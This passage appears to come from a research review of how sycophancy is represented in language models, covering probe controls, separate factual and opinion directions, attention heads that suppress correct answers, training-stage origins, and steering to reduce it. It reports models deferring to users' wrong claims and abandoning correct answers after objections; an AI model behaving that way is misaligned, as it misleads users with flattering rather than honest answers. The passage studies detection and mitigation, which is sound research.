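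Stricter controls explain less than one might expect. Overfitting produced the 0.81 in the September pilot, but the other groups scored their probes on held-out data, so overfitting is unlikely to explain their high scores. The missing control is usually a text baseline. When Baez and colleagues ran one, it accounted for most of the result.

### One label, several mechanisms

In Llama, the probe trained on half of each type scored 0.92 on both factual and opinion sycophancy, matching the probes trained on a single type. Yet the directions for the two types were nearly perpendicular, and a probe trained on either type did poorly on the other.

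A probe can detect sycophancy perfectly even if the model represents two kinds of it separately. Suppose giving way on a fact moves the hidden state from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and giving way on an opinion moves it from (0, 0) to (0, 2). A probe with weights (1, 1) gives every sycophantic reply a score of 2 and every other reply 0, so its AUROC is 1.0. But (1, 1) is the average of two directions, one for facts and one for opinions. Steering along it would change both behaviours, which might be mistaken for evidence that they share a mechanism.

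Other evidence suggests that "sycophancy" covers more than one mechanism. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that 8 of the 10 most influential early heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming it, but only 4 did when the user expressed doubt without proposing an answer. Several of the heads specific to doubt encoded the original correct answer, apparently to suppress it.

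The two behaviours also seem to arise at different points in training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages. Every base model, trained only to predict text, deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping an answer after an objection was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training.

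Even for a single behaviour, the examples used to compute a direction can affect how well it steers the model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three directions for giving in to the user and found that the best one for steering came from replies that explicitly agreed or disagreed, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake."

Separating the mechanisms can improve control, though the evidence is modest. In Llama, Baez and colleagues' combined direction lowered factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before the replies deteriorated too much. Using both directions, each with its own strength, lowered them to 9% and 7%. Part of that gain may come from having two strengths to tune instead of one. For a probe, a simpler precaution is to train on one kind of sycophancy and test on another. The problem shows up in the transfer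 scores of 0.61 and 0.70 but not in the combined probe's score of 0.92.
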